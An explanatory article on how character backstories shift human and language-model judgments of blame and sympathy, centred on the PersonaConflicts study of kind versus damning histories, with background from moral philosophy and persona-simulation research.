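# How character backstories in language-model role-play change blame and sympathy

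## What a backstory does to a judgment of fault

Language models, the AI programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can invent and play characters. People use these characters for interactive fiction and companionship, and researchers use them as stand-ins for survey respondents. The characters usually have a past, which can change how a reader judges what they say. Suppose a mother tells her daughter, "You should spend more time at home with me." The sentence reads as grief if she lost her husband in the spring, but as another attempt at control if she has spent years deciding whom her daughter may see. *Words Like Knives* (Shen, Yerukola and colleagues, 2025) uses this line as the opening example for an experiment on opposed histories. It is fairly easy to show that a backstory changes such a judgment, but measuring the change does not settle whether the judgment ought to change.

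A *persona* is the character that a developer or user tells a language model to play or describe. A *backstory* is the account of a character's past and relationships that accompanies what the character says or does. The *judge* is the person or model who evaluates a character's words or acts, and may also have a persona. The *judged character* is the one being evaluated, here the mother. *Blame* is a judgment that someone is at fault, which researchers record as a rating, a verdict or a severity score. *Sympathy* is concern for a character or personal identification with them. It needs to be measured separately because people can feel a lot of sympathy for someone they still blame.

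### Where a backstory can sit

The mother's widowhood belongs to the backstory of the character being judged. A developer can also give a backstory to the model that judges her, for instance by telling it that it is a family mediator who grew up with an overbearing father. Or the user may supply her own history, describing her estrangement from her parents before asking whether the mother in the scene was wrong.

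A changed verdict means different things depending on whose history changed it. New facts about the mother may be reasons to judge her differently. A history given to the judge leaves those facts unchanged, but a developer simulating a population may welcome the varied verdicts, since people with different lives do disagree about mothers. A user's history doesn't change the facts about the mother either. It can properly affect how gently the model answers or what advice it adds, but a user who asks a plain question about a stranger's fault has little use for an answer fitted to her own childhood.

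Prompts often mix the backstory of the character who judges with evidence about the character being judged. When a model plays a daughter judging her mother, much of the daughter's backstory may consist of things the mother did. A tester who rewrites that backstory changes both the judge and the evidence, and so cannot tell which change affected the verdict.

### Why developers write life stories

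A simple way to give a model a persona is to list traits such as age, gender, income, education and party. Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* that a model given such a list answers as an outsider imagines a member of the group would, which they call shallow binding. Their alternative is an autobiography. It draws on the psychologist Dan McAdams's theory of narrative identity, in which a person's self is "the internalized and evolving story" they construct to make sense of their life. An autobiography connects upbringing, relationships and turning points across time, which a list of traits does not.

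Kang and colleagues generate backstories by simulating interviews. They take open-ended questions from the American Voices Project, an oral-history collection, and put them one at a time to a *base model*, which has learned to continue text but has not been trained further to act as an assistant. Earlier answers stay in the prompt as the interview proceeds. A second model rejects answers that contradict earlier ones or plainly do not belong in an interview, such as a speaker raised in California later claiming to have always lived in another state, or a stray line crediting someone for sound effects. The base model then generates a new answer and the interview continues. The finished backstories average about 2,500 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and because no human has to check them, the researchers could produce some 40,000. They then ask each persona demographic questions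 and match it to a real survey respondent.

One study tested personas with backstories on surveys in which American Democrats and Republicans describe their own party and the other one, so the backstory belongs to the one judging. On the study's measure, the distribution of the personas' answers was up to 87% closer to that of real respondents than the distributions earlier methods produced. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (Moon, Kang and colleagues, 2026) extends the method from opinions to conduct. In the dictator game, one of its tests, a player decides how to split a sum of money with someone else. Human Democrats in a 2014 study gave fellow Democrats 0.66 more than they gave Republicans, and human Republicans favoured their own side by 0.65. Given demographic questions and answers, the model Qwen-2.5 72B produced gaps of 1.66 for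 Democrats and 0.26 for Republicans. Given long backstories, it produced 0.72 and 0.73. Long backstories did not always come closer to the human results. In a trust game from 2019, where the human Democrats' gap was 2.11, the smaller model Mistral-Small came closer with a short first-person biography (2.20) than with a long backstory (1.49).

Both papers measure success by how closely personas resemble people, and people are partisan. A persona does well if it reproduces the hostility that the person it represents feels toward the other party. A more detailed backstory may therefore make a model's judgments more lifelike without making them fairer.

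Moon and colleagues argue that training a model as an assistant, as is done with the models most people use, weakens or removes negative human traits, so that everyone it simulates comes out above average. If they are right, a chat model asked to invent a past, without being told to make it a hard one, will tend to leave out the neglect, failure and cruelty that judgments of blame often depend on.

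### Anger, pity and the case of Robert Harris

Psychologists have an explanation for why a person's past matters to onlookers. Bernard Weiner proposed in 1985 that people who see something go wrong look for its cause, and that their feelings depend partly on whether the person involved could have controlled it. They tend to feel anger if the cause was controllable and pity if it was not. A teacher, for example, is angry at a pupil who did not try but sorry for one who cannot do the work. People use this rule when they make excuses. Someone who has missed a dinner is more likely to mention a flat tyre than a good television programme. Yao (2023) recounts that Weiner at first treated control and responsibility as the same thing, but later held that perceived control leads people to perceive responsibility.

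The evidence for these links is strong. Reisenzein (2014) judged that probably no other theory of its type had been tested so extensively, and Weiner, in *The Contributions of an Attribution Approach to Emotion and Motivation*, calls the findings "definitively replicable". But these links are tendencies, and a person can feel guilty about something they never controlled.

The theory is awkward to apply to the mother because she chose her words but did not choose to be widowed. A backstory can give a character's need or temperament a cause outside her control, while the act itself stays as controllable as before. Onlookers then have grounds for both pity and anger.

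Philosophers know this problem through a much darker case, that of Robert Alton Harris. The *Executed Inmate Summary* from California's prison authority, CDCR, gives July 5, 1978 as the date of the crime for which the state later executed him. He murdered two sixteen-year-old boys, John Mayeski and Michael Baker, because he and his brother wanted their car for a bank robbery. Harris told the boys they would not be hurt, shot them both, and afterwards laughed about it and ate the lunch they had left behind. Harris's own childhood was appalling. His father beat him and threatened to shoot him, his mother abandoned him at fourteen, and he spent most of his teens in custody, where other inmates raped him.

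Gary Watson discussed the case in *Responsibility and the Limits of Evil* (1987). He drew on P. F. Strawson's idea that blame is fundamentally a response to the good or ill will that people show one another. On that view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* explains, we stop blaming people in two sorts of situation, which Watson labels excuses and exemptions. Someone who did harm by accident has an *excuse*, because the act showed no ill will. A young child or a severely impaired adult has an *exemption*, because nobody can reasonably demand better of them. Harris had no excuse in this sense, and whether he had an exemption is far from obvious.

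Yet Holton writes in *Free Will XI*, his lecture notes on Watson's essay, that learning of Harris's childhood qualifies our condemnation of him without ending it. It is surprisingly hard to say why. Watson suggests that blame is partly a way of addressing someone, and that it is out of place when the person cannot take the message in. But whether Harris could take it in depends on what he was like as an adult, and how he came to be that way seems irrelevant. Another explanation is that the childhood left him no choice. Watson rejects this because our reaction is "No wonder!" and never "It had to be!" Holton wonders whether that reply is sufficient, since perhaps it is enough that the childhood *caused* Harris's character, whether or not it made the murders inevitable. Watson concludes that we want to see Harris as both a victim and a perpetrator, and that the two views do not merge.

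Watson later distinguished attributing an act to someone, as a sign of what they value, from holding them accountable for it, which involves demands and sanctions and therefore raises questions of fairness. A squalid upbringing may be a reason to go easier on someone when holding them accountable, even if the act still reflects what they value. The philosopher Craig Agule thinks blame and sympathy are both fitting responses to wrongdoers with terrible histories, but that each interferes with the other. He thinks such cases bear mainly on whether and how to blame, and reveal less about responsibility itself than philosophers have supposed.

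### Histories of how a character was formed

Ordinary people reason in something like this divided way. Gill and Cerce ran six experiments in *He Never Willed to Have the Will He Has* (2017) on what they call historicist narratives, which are stories of how an unfortunate life gave a wrongdoer an immoral character. In an account for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Gill describes offenders ranging from a man who was arrogant and dismissive about other people's intelligence to a multiple murderer with a history of torturing animals. The narrative lowered blame in every case.

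Gill and Cerce distinguish two things that people may mean by free will. *Freedom of action* is the power to choose at the moment of acting, and *control of self-formation* is being the source of one's own lasting dispositions. The narratives had no effect on perceived freedom of action. Participants still thought that the offender could have chosen otherwise, whatever had happened to him as a boy. But they came to think that he had never chosen to be the kind of man who wants to do such things, and this judgment accounted for the drop in blame. This comes close to Holton's version of the objection. Biological explanations of the offender instead lowered blame by reducing his perceived freedom of action.

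Gill and Cerce also tested rival explanations, but neither a change in how intentional the act seemed nor a perception that the offender had suffered explained the result. The second finding matters for test design because it means that blame can fall for reasons other than sympathy, so a sympathy score is a poor substitute for a blame score.

After reading an offender's history, participants had less desire to see him humiliated or his property destroyed, but they were as keen as before to press him, without violence, to become a better man. Watson had argued that people can have the second desire without the first. Smith, in *Gary Watson*, quotes his examples of Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who confronted their oppressors and demanded better of them without malice, and agrees that one can hold people responsible without wanting them to suffer. A backstory may therefore have a large effect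 on answers about punishment but a smaller one on answers about fault.

### Evidence, mitigation and irrelevant cues

All this suggests three ways for a backstory to act on a judgment, and they deserve different treatment.

A backstory may be evidence about intent. "I know where you live" is a pleasantry from a neighbour offering a lift, but a threat from a man who has made threats before. The history changes the best guess about what the speaker means. On Strawson's account, blame responds mostly to that meaning, so a judge would be wrong to ignore the earlier threats.

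A backstory may mitigate fault, leaving the intent as it was but giving a reason to blame less, or less harshly. Harris meant to kill. The controlling mother may mean to control, and may have learned it from a parent who did the same to her. How much this should count is an open moral question, and some would say it should affect only the sentence or the tone, not the verdict. Isserow (2024), in *Situational Dependence and Blame's Arrow*, observes that circumstances can partly excuse a wrong and that people are rather bad at detecting such circumstances in others. If so, a backstory that makes them visible may correct a judgment that was too harsh.

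Or it may be an irrelevant cue, a detail with no bearing on what the character did, meant or could control, such as her mother's name or the town she grew up in. If the verdict on her changes when her hometown changes from Bristol to Leeds, we don't need a theory of responsibility to see the mistake. This is the only one of the three kinds of detail for which any shift is plainly an error, because the correct shift is known in advance to be zero. Evidence and mitigation should move the verdict, or arguably should, so a judge can err by moving too little as well as too much. To call such a shift an error, a tester needs a further standard, such as an argument about what the fact shows or the reactions of a good sample of people, though those people may also be wrong.

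A *relevant backstory* contains a past fact that gives a defensible reason to judge the act differently. Whether a fact is relevant depends on the question. A character's poverty has some bearing on how much to blame her for stealing food, but none on whether she lied to her sister about a birthday. A bereavement may be a good reason for more sympathy without being a reason to change the judgment of fault. The hard cases are details that seem like evidence because of a stereotype. Readers may treat a character's accent as a clue to his honesty and sincerely believe they are weighing facts.

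### Four terms for measuring a shift

To isolate the effect of a backstory, a tester needs a *matched pair*, which is two versions of one case that differ only in the feature being tested. In a 200-word scene, for example, the 15 words that describe a character's past might change while the other 185 stay the same. If the second version is also longer or more emotional, the pair is no longer matched and the result is hard to interpret.

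The *flip rate* is the share of matched pairs in which the verdict changes between the two versions. If a model's verdict changes in 30 of 200 pairs, the flip rate is 15%.

Some of those flips would have happened without the backstory. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a different verdict on a second run. The *noise floor* is how often a judge changes its verdict when the identical case is run again, and a flip rate is hard to interpret without it. If 12 of 200 unchanged cases flip on a rerun, the noise floor is 6%, and only about nine percentage points of the 15% above can be attributed to the backstory.

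Verdicts are also coarse, since a blame rating can rise from 2 to 4 on a ten-point scale without changing the verdict from "not at fault" to "at fault". For ratings, researchers therefore often report *Cohen's d*, the difference between two average ratings divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of individual ratings around their average. If readers of the kind history give the mother an average blame of 3.0, readers of the damning one give her 3.5, and individual ratings typically spread by 1.0, then d is 0.5. By a common convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one, but d can be much higher. In the partisan surveys that Kang and colleagues used, it was about 2.2, with a gap of about 1.6 points between the two parties' ratings. The same half-point increase in blame gives a larger d when judges mostly agree with one another, because their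 ratings are less spread out.

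## The same argument read with a kind or a damning history

The line about spending more time at home comes from an experiment in which Shen and colleagues gave people the same conversation between two characters with one of two histories of their relationship, either kind to a particular speaker or damning. Real arguments between partners or relatives are mostly private, so the researchers had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, write the conversations and the histories. Their PersonaConflicts corpus contains 5,772 dialogues with two backstories each. The 91 people who rated a sample of it judged the same speaker clearly differently depending on the history. Whether an ordinary backstory would have as strong an effect depends partly on how the researchers made the material.

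### Making the dialogues

The characters came from an earlier project, *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a text environment where language models play characters with private goals, such as selling a chair for $90 to someone who wants to pay $80. GPT-4 generated 40 characters for it, each with an age, an occupation, personality traits, moral values, a decision-making style and a secret. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that these 40 represent only a small part of the possible characters.

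Shen and colleagues paired these profiles and asked the model whether the two people could plausibly be friends, partners or relatives. A grandmother, for instance, must be much older than her grandson. This left 74 relationships, split about evenly among the three types. The researchers based the situations on 39 human needs, such as respect, from the work of Marshall Rosenberg, who developed a method of talking through conflict called nonviolent communication. The corpus size of 5,772 matches one conflict and one non-conflict dialogue for each combination of relationship and need (74 × 39 × 2).

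Rosenberg also described five harmful ways of talking, which he counted as "violent" even though they involve no physical force:

- moralistic judgment, as in "You're just a selfish person";
- unfavourable comparison, as in "No one else is as dramatic as you";
- denial of responsibility, as in "You got mad first, that's why I'm like this";
- a demand that carries a threat or plays on guilt;
- talk of what someone deserves, as in "She messed up, so she deserves it."

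For the conflict dialogues, GPT-4 had to choose one of these for each character and use it in only one or two of the conversation's 10 to 15 turns. The instructions called for "extremely subtle" conflict, with both characters responsible for it. The non-conflict dialogues had to be neutral and ambiguous, so that their meaning would depend on the characters' past. One example was "You look better in the other dress", which is harmless from an honest friend but less so from a controlling partner.

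The researchers deliberately kept both kinds of dialogue ambiguous enough for a backstory to change the meaning. A backstory would do much less to change the meaning of an open insult. Text is also more ambiguous than speech, because a listener can often hear whether "You should move on with your life" is worried or contemptuous. Shen and colleagues list the absence of pitch and tone as one of the study's limitations, and this absence probably makes readers rely more on the backstory than people in the same room would.

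### Writing two opposed histories

GPT-4 wrote the histories with the finished dialogue in the prompt. Each history was a paragraph at most and could not mention the conversation. The model chose which of the two characters the histories would show in a better or worse light. Shen and colleagues told it to convey the relationship through events instead of stating what it was like.

If Moon and colleagues are right about assistant training, chat models may tend to leave cruelty out of the lives they invent, but here the researchers requested it. In their prompt, they asked for "extremely" opposite interpretations of the conversation and suggested giving the characters an "extremely toxic relationship under the hood" in one story and an extremely positive one in the other. They also suggested shifting fault from one speaker to the other, or implying that one was gaslighting the other (manipulating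 them into doubting their own memory or judgment).

In the prompt's example, Mel refuses to let her daughter Lina go to a friend's house at the weekend. In the damning version, Mel is a toxic and controlling mother. The prompt suggests two kind versions. Either Lina has a record of lying about where she is going and getting drunk with her friends, or Mel has recently lost a friend and wants her daughter's company. The record of lying gives Mel a good reason to refuse by making Lina look worse, while the bereavement makes Mel's clinginess easier to forgive without affecting Lina's reputation.

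So the two histories of a dialogue can differ in what happened, who was at fault, length and emotional force all at once, which means they aren't strictly matched. The experiment measures the effect of the whole paragraph and can't show which fact in it mattered.

It also measures something close to the largest effect a one-paragraph backstory could have. The model writing the backstory was given the conversation it had to excuse or condemn, chose which character to focus on, and was told to go to extremes. Few real relationships have a past that explains a single conversation so neatly.

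### What the raters reported

For the human study, Shen and colleagues wrote two histories for each of 120 dialogues, making 240 versions. They recruited 91 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. 55 people read only damning histories and 36 read only kind ones. In this between-subjects design, nobody saw both versions of a dialogue, which could have revealed the study's purpose. Two people rated each version, and each rating took about 17 minutes and paid $3.

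The raters read about the characters and then the conversation. They first judged a character as a whole: how much they sympathised with or personally related to them, how understandable their way of communicating was, whether their intentions toward the other person were good or bad, and whether they were a problematic communicator. Then they rated each line of the dialogue on a four-point scale for how problematic, meaning potentially harmful to the listener, it was. This is the study's closest measure of blame, though a line can hurt someone without anybody being much at fault.

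The table gives the differences for the character GPT-4 had chosen to help or harm. The last column converts Cohen's d into the chance that a random rating from the damning group is harsher than a random one from the kind group, assuming bell-shaped ratings. If the history made no difference, that chance would be 50%.

| Judgment | Cohen's d, damning compared with kind | Chance that the damning group's rating is harsher |
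|---|---|---|
| Sympathy for the character | −0.92 | 74% |
| Good intent toward the other person | −0.65 | 68% |
| Understandability of their communication | −0.61 | 67% |
| Problematic communicator, whole conversation | 0.55 | 65% |
| Problematic line, single turn | 0.23 | 56% |

Sympathy changed most, with a difference that is large by the usual convention. The difference for a single line is small, and the others are medium. The understandability result is the least surprising and mainly confirms that GPT-4 followed the prompt, which told it to write one history that would make the language "MORE understandable". The prompt did not mention readers' sympathy, but it would be hard to follow these instructions without affecting it.

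Nearly 88% of raters agreed or strongly agreed that the conversations and backstories were believable, and the researchers based their later analyses only on the believable ones. One skeptical rater thought that a character's last reply, after such a heated exchange, would be realistic only as sarcasm. Believable material can still be melodramatic. For example, a controlling mother with no redeeming features is believable because some people have such a mother.

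### Why one line moves less than its speaker

The effect on a single line (0.23) is less than half the effect on the judgment of the same character's communication overall (0.55), and a quarter of the effect on sympathy. This is partly because most lines contain nothing to reinterpret. Someone who speaks six times in a conflict dialogue makes only one or two barbed remarks, because the prompt allowed no more. If the damning history adds 0.6 points to the rating of one barbed remark and nothing to the other five lines, the average over the six rises by only 0.1. Non-conflict dialogues would dilute the effect further if the sample included them.

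The lines also range from harmless small talk to accusations, so their ratings vary widely whatever the history. This variation makes Cohen's d smaller for the same shift in points. Disagreement between raters adds to the variation.

Arithmetic is probably only part of the explanation, because the questions also differ. A backstory is information about a person, and so are judgments of sympathy and intent. How much a sentence might hurt the listener depends partly on who says it, but also on the words, which stayed the same. "You're such an idiot" hurts coming from almost anyone. The order of the questions may also have mattered, since raters judged the character before going back over the exact wording.

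Shen and colleagues did not test these explanations against one another. Subtle dialogues and extreme histories should make a large effect more likely, but the average line moved only a little.

### Does sympathy produce the leniency?

Shen and colleagues found that the histories changed both sympathy and the rating of the character's communication, so they used mediation analysis to examine whether the change in sympathy led to the change in the rating. This method tries to split an effect into a part that passes through an intermediate variable, here sympathy, and a remainder. The most common way to calculate the first part, according to the statistics text *Traditional Approach*, is to multiply the effect of the histories on sympathy by the effect of sympathy on the rating.

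A kind history went with more sympathy, with a coefficient of 0.31. More sympathy went with a lower rating of problematic communication, with a coefficient of −0.46. The indirect effect is therefore

0.31 × (−0.46) ≈ −0.14.

If both steps are causal, a kind history lowers the problem rating through sympathy by about 0.14, probably in standard deviations. The published figures aren't consistent enough to calculate the share of the total effect that sympathy explains. With two groups of equal size, a d of 0.92 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.42, well above 0.31. The mediation model probably used a different set of ratings or a different scaling.

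The second step is the larger difficulty, because the researchers controlled which history people read but not how sympathetic they felt. The −0.46 is a correlation between two answers on the same questionnaire, and it could arise even if sympathy had no influence on the other rating. Raters who decide that Mel is manipulating Lina may lose sympathy for Mel as a result. Some raters may also be more generous in general, giving everyone more sympathy and judging everyone less harshly.

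Perceived intent is a more serious rival explanation. The damning histories made the character's intentions look worse, which is a reason both to feel less sympathy for the character and to find their words more harmful. Sympathy and leniency would then rise and fall together even if neither affected the other. The assumptions of mediation analysis listed in *Traditional Approach* include that there are no such unmeasured common causes and that the intermediate variable is measured without error. The sympathy question may not meet the second assumption either, because it combined feeling for a character with personally relating to them. Gill and Cerce's experiments on offenders with terrible childhoods also give some reason for caution, because blame fell but the offender's suffering did not explain why.

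A better test would vary the bereavement and the history of control separately, giving four versions of Mel. If readers felt sorrier for a bereaved, controlling Mel than for one who was only controlling, and judged her intentions equally bad but her words less problematic, sympathy would be a much more likely cause. The prompt steered GPT-4 away from such a character and combined reasons for pity with signs of good intent in the same story, so their effects are hard to separate in this study.

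### Which history moved the ratings

Every rater in the study read a history with the dialogue, so there is no baseline to show how much each history changed the ratings. Suppose, hypothetically, that average sympathy was 3.5 with the kind history and 2.5 with the damning one. If people who read only the dialogue would have given 3.4, the damning history caused almost all of the difference, but if they would have given 2.6, the kind history did.

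Shen and colleagues compared negative backstories with positive ones, so their statement that sympathy was lower "when a negative backstory was present" is a little misleading, because it suggests a comparison with no backstory. The difference matters to a game developer who wants to know whether an ugly past will turn players against a character or a sad past will win them over. Adding a third group with no backstory would have required 240 more questionnaires, or $720 at the rate the researchers paid. They did give language models the dialogues both with and without a history.

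### How firm the numbers are

Two people rated each of 120 dialogues in each condition, producing 240 questionnaires per condition, or about 4.4 for each of the 55 people who read damning histories and 6.7 for each of the 36 who read kind ones. Shen and colleagues compared the groups with independent t-tests, which treat every rating as though it came from a different person, so one harsh rater who fills in seven questionnaires counts as seven harsh people. This makes results look more certain than they are, especially for single lines, where one person supplies many ratings.

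A rough check is to keep the published effect sizes but count each rater only once. The test statistic is then d multiplied by about 4.7 (√(55 × 36 / 91)), and it must reach roughly 2 for a result to be statistically significant. Sympathy gives 4.3, intent 3.0, understandability 2.8 and problematic communication over the whole conversation 2.6, so all four remain significant, but the single line gives only 1.1. The check is too harsh in some ways, because averaging several answers from one person reduces noise and because both groups rated the same dialogues, which a better analysis could use. Even so, the effect on single lines most needs rechecking.

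Such an analysis may be possible, because a reply in *The Case for an NVC-Annotated Dataset*, a forum thread started by Anthony Brasher, says the public version of the corpus has separate files of raw and aggregated human ratings. A model that accounts for both raters and dialogues could use the raw ratings, but it could not fix any flaw in how people were assigned to the two groups. Shen and colleagues say that they assigned people to one condition and barred them from the other, but they do not mention random assignment, so a difference between the people in each group could explain some of the gap.

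Raters agreed with each other only moderately. Pairs of raters gave the same answer about how problematic a line was 80% of the time with a damning history and 78% with a kind one, but much of that agreement was about harmless lines, which were easy to judge. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.44 with the damning history and 0.34 with the kind one. Shen and colleagues suspect that the kind histories left more to interpretation, or that people had trouble reconciling an apparently happy relationship with the quarrel they had just read.

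Raters disagreed more over some types of line than others. For moralistic judgments, the overlap between two raters' labels, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about the same with either history (0.62 and 0.65). For demands, it fell from 0.44 with a damning history to 0.16 with a kind one. Some of the fall may be because rarer labels are harder to agree on, but demands can also be hard to identify. A reply in Brasher's thread observes that the wording of a request may not reveal whether it is a demand, and that this may become clear only after the other person declines. A damning history can supply that evidence by describing what happened the last time Lina said no.

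### The authors' ethical warning

Shen and colleagues hope that software given a couple's or a family's history could help them communicate. In their ethical statement, they warn that the same software could influence how people see one another or manipulate them emotionally, particularly in abusive relationships. They write that adding a backstory may amplify or reduce blame and sympathy, and mention the risk of "biased or one-dimensional framing". They want such tools to assist people without telling them what to do, and to avoid reinforcing stereotypes, excusing manipulation or reducing complicated relationships to labels.

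Their own results support the warning about blame and sympathy well. One paragraph of backstory from GPT-4 separated two groups of readers by nearly a full standard deviation in sympathy, although the conversation they read was identical. The readers were not necessarily wrong to respond to the backstory. If Mel really has controlled Lina for years, that is evidence about what she means, and in fiction the backstory is true because the author says so. A mediation app would get its history from one or both of the people in the quarrel, with no guarantee that it was true, and someone who wanted to excuse their own cruelty could supply a kind one. The experiment gives good reason to think that a reader who believed it would judge them less harshly.

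The main evidence for the worry about one-dimensional framing is the prompt, in which the researchers themselves asked for extreme toxicity and extreme warmth. The human results provide little evidence about stereotypes, because the study compared kind and damning histories, not characters of different gender, age or class. No one in the study used a mediation tool during a real argument, so the danger of emotional manipulation remains a reasonable inference from how strangers judged fictional people.

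*AI YOU Town* (2026), a later paper on digital twins, leaves out most of what made the corpus interesting. It uses the corpus as a test in which a model reads the scenario and the dialogue and must answer only "conflict" or "nonconflict".

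## How models judged the same conversations

Shen and colleagues also gave the dialogues from the human study to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model rated every line first on its own, then with the whole conversation, and finally with the conversation and either the kind or the damning history.

The models answered two of the questions that people had answered. They rated how problematic a line was, from 1 to 4, and predicted whether it would make the listener feel worse, the same or better. Each answer was scored against the average answer of the two people who had rated that version. A model that had not seen the history was still scored against people who had, so its score shows how well the conversation alone predicts their judgments.

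### Agreement with people

Shen and colleagues scored the models with F1, which balances two kinds of mistake. Suppose people rate 40 lines "very problematic" and a model gives that rating to 50 lines, including 30 of those 40. The model's precision is 60% (30 of its 50) and its recall is 75% (30 of people's 40). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or about 67%. The overall score combines the F1 scores for the four possible ratings.

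The table gives the scores for problematic lines, in percent.

| Model | History people had read | Line alone | With conversation | With conversation and history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Damning | 41.59 | 42.98 | 45.56 |
| GPT-4o | Kind | 43.57 | 45.96 | 48.07 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Damning | 43.83 | 52.75 | 37.38 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Kind | 42.66 | 48.08 | 49.38 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Damning | 42.11 | 45.33 | 37.37 |
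| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Kind | 42.73 | 45.99 | 46.54 |

Seeing the conversation raised every score, though GPT-4o's small gain on the damning versions was not statistically significant. Adding a kind history did not significantly raise any model's score. Adding a damning one raised GPT-4o's score by 2.6 points but lowered Gemini's by 8 and Llama's by more than 15, leaving those two further from people's ratings than when they had seen a single line with no context.

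Even the best score, 52.75, is modest. This is partly because the models were scored against a noisy standard, the judgments of two people who agreed only moderately.

### What F1 leaves out

F1 counts only exact matches, so it doesn't measure how far a wrong answer is from the right one or in which direction. Suppose readers rate ten lines 2 after the kind history and 3 after the damning one. One model answers 2 every time, while another answers 2 after the kind history and 4 after the damning one. Both match people on all ten kind versions and none of the damning ones, so their F1 scores are identical. But a developer would need to make the first model more sensitive to the history and the second less sensitive.

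Llama's score fell 15 points once the damning history was in the prompt, so its answers must have changed, but the fall doesn't show whether they became harsher or more lenient. An unchanged score is even less informative, because better answers on some lines can offset worse ones on others. Shen and colleagues conclude in their abstract that models "struggle to meaningfully leverage those backstories", which could describe either of the two imaginary models.

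### How far the models moved

To find the direction, one needs the signed error, which is the model's average rating minus people's. Shen and colleagues report most of these errors, and from them it is possible to calculate an *excess shift*: how much further a model's ratings move between two backstories than people's ratings do. In full, it is

(model with damning history − model with kind history) − (people with damning history − people with kind history).

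Rearranging the terms gives the model's error with the damning history minus its error with the kind one, so the original ratings aren't needed. Shen and colleagues do not report the last column below, which is calculated from their published errors.

| Model | Error with damning history | Error with kind history | Excess shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.25 | +0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +0.10 | −0.04 | 0.14 |
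| GPT-4o | Not significant (size not given) | −0.07 | About 0.07 if the missing error is zero |

On average, Llama's and Gemini's ratings moved 0.14 points further than people's did, as if one line in seven had moved a whole point too far and the rest had matched the human shift. The difference is small, but so was the shift in people's ratings of single lines. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, which is a guess, the published effect size of 0.23 corresponds to a human shift of about 0.2 points. The two models would then have moved by about 0.35 points.

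The subtraction also separates overreaction from general harshness. With either history, Llama rated lines an average of 0.18 points more problematic than people did, while Gemini's average error was only 0.03. Yet their excess shifts are the same. Telling Llama to be more lenient across the board might reduce its errors but would not change its excess shift.

These figures are less precise than two decimal places suggest, and the published results don't allow a confidence interval for the difference. Shen and colleagues kept only the versions that raters found believable, so the damning and kind histories may not accompany exactly the same lines. If the people who read damning histories happened to be harsher judges, the measured human shift is too large and the true excess shift is larger than 0.14.

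It is also unclear whether the models' errors cover both speakers' lines. Shen and colleagues limited the human analysis to the character whom the histories were written to help or harm, but they do not mention the same limit for the models' errors. If those errors include both speakers, a model that became too harsh on Mel and too soft on Lina could have a small average excess shift while misjudging both women.

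### Did the models excuse harmful speech?

In Shen and colleagues' error analysis, Llama rated lines with damning histories 0.25 points too high on average and Gemini rated them 0.10 points too high, so both models tended to condemn too much. This conflicts with Shen and colleagues' suggestion that the models did worse with these histories because they took "emotionally complex backstory cues as indicators of justified behavior" and so rated harmful speech as less problematic. They acknowledge in the same analysis that Gemini's shifts were more extreme than people's.

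The two accounts could both be true if they apply to different lines. If Mel has controlled her daughter for years, Mel's remarks look worse, but Lina also has an excuse for snapping back. A model that exaggerated both effects, but the first one more, would still have a positive average error. Separate errors for each speaker would settle this. Without them, overreaction fits the published averages better as the explanation for the fall in F1.

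### Examples in the prompt

When Shen and colleagues added a history, they also guided the models by telling them to consider how it might change the meaning of the line and giving worked examples that tied particular histories to particular scores. In these examples, "You should spend more time at home with me" scored 4 from someone emotionally controlling but 2 from someone grieving. Telling someone to move on with their life scored 4 from a cold speaker and 3 from a blunt friend who meant well. The remark about the other dress scored 4 from a partner who criticises appearance and 2 from a friend with fashion sense.

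In all three examples the damning history gets the maximum score, and the two histories differ by about 1.7 points on average, several times any plausible estimate of the human shift for an average line. The examples themselves are reasonable, because each uses a sentence whose meaning depends heavily on who says it, but a model that applied the pattern to every line would shift its scores far too much.

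The third condition added both the characters' past and examples showing which way that past should push the rating, so the results can't show how the model would have used the history without the examples. The examples are unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, since GPT-4o was given the same ones and came closer to people's ratings when given the damning history. A cleaner test would supply the history without the examples.

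### How the listener would feel

On the second question, damning histories raised the F1 for predicting the listener's feelings from 58.81 to 60.27 for GPT-4o and from 58.24 to 61.38 for Llama, but lowered it from 60.62 to 48.25 for Gemini. Kind histories again made no significant difference.

With the same history in the prompt, Llama therefore got better at predicting how a line would feel but worse at rating how problematic it was. The coarser scale for feelings may be part of the reason. A model that exaggerates the harm of a remark and rates it 4 instead of 3 gets the problem rating wrong, but on the feelings question it can only answer "worse", which is probably right. This can't explain the results for Gemini, whose predictions also became less accurate on the coarser scale.

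With kind histories, all three models overestimated how good the listener would feel. On a scale where 1 is "worse", 2 is "the same" and 3 is "better", GPT-4o's predictions were too high by 0.12, and Llama's and Gemini's by 0.08. With damning histories, GPT-4o's and Llama's predictions were still slightly too high, but Gemini's were too low by 0.07. The abstract's claim that models "consistently" overestimate how good a message will make someone feel is therefore too strong. Gemini's change from 0.08 too high to 0.07 too low means that its predictions moved about 0.15 points further between the two histories than people's did.

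For a mediation app, underestimating how much a message will hurt is probably more dangerous than overestimating it, because someone warned of the hurt might decide not to send the message.

### Newer models

Developers have since replaced all three models, so these scores are a poor guide to what a current chatbot would do. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on newer models, and *AI YOU Town*, the later paper that used the corpus, left out the characters' histories. Several studies from 2026 test parts of the question, though.

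*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) comes closest to measuring excess shift directly. Sauter and Schirmer tested 22 models and 132 people on dilemmas in which someone can break a moral rule to help others, and changed who needed the help, for instance from unknown hostages to the person's own family. This raised the share of people choosing to break the rule by 12.2 percentage points across the 20 dilemmas they judged. Across a larger set of 108 dilemmas, it raised the probability of models choosing to break the rule by an average of 6.3 points for closed models, whose developers do not release them for download, and 4.8 points for open ones.

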